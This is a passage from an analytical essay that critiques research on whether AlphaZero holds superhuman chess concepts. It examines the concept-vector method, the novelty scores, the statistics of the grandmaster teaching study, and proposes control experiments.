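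Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, compared games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. The version from step 32,000 beat the one from step 16,000 in all 100 games, and Kramnik thought it valued pieces much more accurately. In versions from steps 64,000 and 128,000, he mainly noticed better judgement about king safety and which attacks would succeed.

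The better-use account predicts gains like these, which an expert can describe in familiar terms. But experts have only familiar terms to use, so they might describe gains from new concepts the same way. Kramnik also compared only versions from roughly the first eighth of training, and new concepts might appear later.

### Searching for concepts without human labels

Schut and colleagues concentrated on late training. They played out 1,308 games of AlphaZero against itself and picked 3,974 positions where the final version and one rated 75 Elo points lower preferred different moves. (The preprint says a 75-point advantage gives an expected score of 0.68, but the standard formula gives 0.61.)

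AlphaZero searches through possible continuations before it moves. Suppose it prefers a line that gains space to one that wins a pawn. Schut and colleagues look for a direction in activation space along which the preferred line always lies at least as far as the rejected one. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations after the same number of moves in the two lines, the vector v must satisfy

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

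where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For plans that work by preventing something, they reverse the inequality. Among the vectors that satisfy all the conditions, they choose the one whose entries have the smallest total size, ignoring signs. This tends to make the vector *sparse*, meaning that most of its entries are zero.

(As printed, this formula has a useless solution, because a vector of zeros meets every condition and has the smallest possible size. The actual calculation must exclude it somehow, perhaps by requiring a minimum gap between the two lines.)

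Each line is 5 or 10 positions long, so even with several rejected lines, one starting position supplies only dozens of conditions for a vector with 16,384 entries. Many different vectors can meet them, including one that represents a pure blend of familiar concepts. If AlphaZero judged positions by poise, the value along the direction for poise would tend to rise over the lines it preferred. The method therefore finds directions related to AlphaZero's choices whether AlphaZero uses new concepts or weighs familiar ones differently.

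Schut and colleagues checked the method on familiar concepts by testing whether the vectors ranked new pairs of examples correctly. At layer 19, the vectors succeeded 99% of the time for the presence of a piece, 92% for 14 strategic themes, and 76% for Stockfish's concepts. For the overall material balance, the success rate was between 60% and 80%, where guessing would give about 50%. Because the method can miss much of a concept as familiar as material balance, a vector that resembles no known concept's vector may still represent a familiar idea.

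### Concepts that another network can learn

Many of the vectors fitted only one position or represented something well known, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. For each vector, they collected *prototypes*, which are positions where the vector separates AlphaZero's preferred line from a rejected one. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version on fewer than 20% of these prototypes. They trained this student network on some of the prototypes and tested it on the others. Requiring a suitable student removed 97.6% of the vectors.

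Students that trained on a concept's prototypes improved more than students that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, even when tested on random positions. This suggests that the prototypes are partly better training material in general. But according to the preprint, the students that trained on prototypes improved most on the concept they had studied, so they also learned something specific to that concept.

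This partly answers CheckRaiseMate's complaint that the concept has no unity. The prototypes have something in common that a network can learn, even if people can't see it. But the common element needn't be new. A student that gives space too little weight could learn from suitable examples to give it more.

### A novelty score in AlphaZero's own terms

Schut and colleagues compared human and machine knowledge by running 17,184 positions from grandmaster games, and the same number from AlphaZero's own games, through AlphaZero's network. They then calculated the *rank* of each set, which is the number of independent directions it spans.

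| | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

At layer 19, AlphaZero's games span about 5% more directions than human games (412 more). Schut and colleagues treat this count, the rank, as a rough proxy for the number of concepts. They rejected the explanation that AlphaZero's games contain more varied positions, because the raw input has a slightly lower rank for those games than for human games.

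That check isn't enough. In an invented example, a layer records whether a king is exposed, whether its side is cramped, and whether both are true.

| Position | Exposed | Cramped | Exposed while cramped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose human games contain only situations A and B, while AlphaZero's games also contain C. With only the first two features, both sets of games have rank 2. Adding the third feature raises the rank of AlphaZero's games to 3 but leaves the human games at 2. The extra direction comes from C, which human players avoid but can describe perfectly well.

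Schut and colleagues used an approximate span test on individual vectors. They found the main directions in which activations from human games and from AlphaZero's games varied, and took the same number of directions from each set. They then measured how closely a weighted sum of each set's directions could reproduce the vector. The *novelty score* is the squared error using the human-game directions minus the squared error using the AlphaZero-game directions. They kept a vector only if its score was positive for every number of directions they tried. This removed 27.1% of the vectors that had passed the first filter, and fewer than 2% of the original vectors passed both.

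A positive score means that the human-game directions miss more of a vector than the AlphaZero-game directions do. The vector can still lie mostly within the human-game span. For example, it passes if the human-game directions miss 30% of its squared length and the AlphaZero-game directions miss 25%.

More importantly, the human-game directions come from AlphaZero's encoding of human games, not from the concepts humans use. If that encoding registers a pattern in grandmaster games that no grandmaster has noticed, the pattern is wrongly counted as human. A familiar concept can also be wrongly counted as new. AlphaZero often advances its a- and h-pawns. If a white pawn stands on h4 more often in its games than in human ones, the direction for "white pawn on h4" could get a positive novelty score, even though any beginner can see the pawn.

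Schut and colleagues also derived the vectors from AlphaZero's games, which should make them easier to reproduce from those games. A useful control would be to derive vectors for familiar ideas, such as king safety, from the same games and count how many pass. If most did, passing would be weak evidence about whether people have the concept.

### What the grandmasters learned

The four participants, thanked by name in the preprint, were Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each received puzzles for three or four concepts, usually different from the other players'. They spent two hours on four puzzles per concept, an hour studying AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles, and then two hours on new puzzles for the same concepts.

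Schut and colleagues report that each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, but that total counts the first set twice. The scores come from 12 to 16 puzzles before the lesson and about as many after it.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 0% to 42% |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 33% to 58% |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 25% to 42% |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 38% to 47% |
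| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | 25% to 47% |

(The preprint gives the fourth player's final score as 44%, which would be 7 of 16.)

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. The journal article reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Scores change by whole puzzles, so if each concept counts as one observation, the standard error consistent with these figures is at least 0.32. That makes the average gain at most about 2.7 standard errors. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gain, but the evidence is weaker than the published standard error would make it.

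The bigger problem is that Schut and colleagues describe no control group of grandmasters who spent the same time studying random positions from AlphaZero's games. The researchers did include a comparison with random positions when they taught student networks, but every grandmaster studied puzzles chosen for particular concepts. We therefore can't tell how much of the grandmasters' improvement came from the concepts and how much from practice or easier puzzles in the second test.

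Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may have primed players to look for complex and counterintuitive moves in general. They think this is less likely with players who routinely look for such moves. But nobody told the grandmasters which puzzles shared a concept. To learn a particular concept, they first had to work out which of a dozen or more puzzles went together, whereas they could learn a general lesson such as "consider quiet moves on the other side of the board" without sorting the puzzles.

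The scoring also rewarded agreement with AlphaZero. An answer counted as correct if the player chose AlphaZero's move and didn't give wrong reasons for it. Schut and colleagues did not exclude positions where other moves were nearly as good. In one position, AlphaZero forced an immediate draw, which a grandmaster called "practically definitely a wrong move" because other moves kept some winning chances without risk. Players could therefore score higher by learning AlphaZero's habits, without finding stronger moves.

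Schut and colleagues call the human study preliminary and the result a proof of concept. Still, the study shows that strong players can learn something in a few hours that helps them predict AlphaZero's moves.

### New knowledge or different priorities

Schut and colleagues claim to have found superhuman knowledge in AlphaZero, but they use the term to include new ways of using old ideas. Much of their explanation of AlphaZero's play describes old ideas used in new ways. They write that AlphaZero gives less importance to material and more to space and piece activity than people do. They also suggest that human players learn rules of thumb, such as bringing the king to safety early, which limit the ideas they consider in a position.

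One of Schut and colleagues' failed lessons closely resembles the invented choice between winning a pawn and gaining space. In the test position, AlphaZero advanced its a-pawn instead of recovering material. The grandmaster rejected the move because Black could try to hold on to the extra material with a rook move. In AlphaZero's analysis, White keeps pushing the pawn, which leaves Black's rook badly placed and weakens Black's pawns. Schut and colleagues attribute AlphaZero's choice to the priority it gives to space and activity. This explanation is the better-use account, although finding the right continuation also takes calculation.

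The grandmasters' comments give some support to both interpretations. They called some ideas "something new" and "not natural". But after seeing AlphaZero choose a quiet pawn move over a sacrifice, one described its play as "technically strong but again within [the] human perspective". Another position required finding a knight sacrifice several moves ahead. The grandmaster called the idea hard to spot, but a player can miss such a move without lacking any concept.

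Schut and colleagues caution against taking familiar descriptions at face value, because any description in ordinary language has to use existing words and so will resemble existing concepts. They add that a concept related to sacrifice, for example, may still be new if it applies to particular arrangements of pieces in its own way. This warning is fair, but it isn't evidence of novelty, because it applies equally to an old idea in an unusual setting. A Padoa pair would be better evidence, because it doesn't depend on how anyone describes the concept.

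### What each view can conclude

On the first view, the data don't show that AlphaZero has a new concept. A proper test needs a limited vocabulary, and McGrath and colleagues have published one, a list of Stockfish functions and more specific ideas. For each surviving concept, researchers could look for Padoa pairs relative to this list. They would then have to ask strong players what distinguishes the positions, since the list leaves out many things players know. For example, when AlphaZero provoked Black into moving a pawn to h6, a grandmaster immediately explained that the pawn would serve as a "hook" for White's pawn advance.

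The student networks give some support to the second view. They learned faster from a concept's prototypes than from random positions, so grouping these positions together is useful to a network. The sparse vectors also give each concept a fairly short description, but in terms of AlphaZero's activations rather than terms chess players use.

Schut and colleagues' attempt to relate the vectors to human concepts suggests that a description in familiar terms could be long. They predicted how strongly each concept was present from the other concepts, both human-labelled ones and AlphaZero's. After they removed near-duplicates, 791 concepts remained, and 29% of the possible links were statistically significant. That is about 228 links into each concept, though chance alone would produce about 40 at their 5% threshold. "Space and recapture" therefore leaves out most of the links, but many of the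 omitted ones may be redundant. These results don't show whether a short description would work, or whether players would use a name often enough to make it worthwhile.

The third view fits the grandmaster study best, since after the lesson the players found moves that they had mostly missed before. But on this view, it also matters whether they could have found those moves by using their old concepts better. The study can't show this, because it didn't give anyone a familiar explanation to practise with. The lesson was also short, with an hour for 12 puzzles, or five minutes each. The experiments on fusing several parts into one perceptual unit used far more practice. The grandmasters more likely changed which familiar ideas they considered than acquired a new unit, though checking this would require response times.

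A sceptic who holds the fourth view will ask whose concepts the comparison starts from. It starts from AlphaZero's encoding of human games, which isn't any person's vocabulary. That encoding also comes from one trained network, and McGrath and colleagues found that training the system again can produce different preferences. In a well-known position from the Ruy Lopez opening, two training runs gave one knight move a probability of about 90%, while two others gave it less than 8% and strongly preferred a pawn move. Human experts consider the two moves equally good. A concept found in several independently trained networks would be less likely to be an accident of one run.

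Neither of the two empirical tests has been done for these concepts. To test the weights, researchers need a recipe in familiar terms whose weights they can round or perturb. Schut and colleagues' contrast between space and material is coarse enough to survive rounding. But the grandmaster who failed to learn it may have needed to know when space matters more, and fixed weights can't express that. For the residual test, researchers could try to predict a surviving concept's score from the familiar concepts on McGrath and colleagues' list.

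### The missing experiment

If a concept left a residual, researchers could run a larger teaching study with three groups. One group would study the concept's prototypes, as the grandmasters did. Another would spend the same time on random positions from AlphaZero's games. A third would study the prototypes together with the best available explanation in familiar terms, including when each idea matters. All three would then take the same test, using positions where one move is clearly better than the others.

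If the first group did no better than the second, the improvement would come from general exposure to AlphaZero's play. If the first group did better than the second but no better than the third, familiar ideas would be enough to teach what the players had learned. The strongest evidence for the new-concepts account would be if players learned to recognise the residual from examples, while players given the familiar explanation handled only the part it covers. The test should include Padoa pairs for the candidate to separate these possibilities.

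Such a study would need many more players. If the true success rates were 47% after studying prototypes and 35% after studying random positions, researchers would need about 260 answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. That would take 22 players per group solving 12 puzzles each, and more in practice because answers from the same player aren't independent. There aren't enough world champions, but strong grandmasters would do if the researchers first checked that the players didn't already know the concept.
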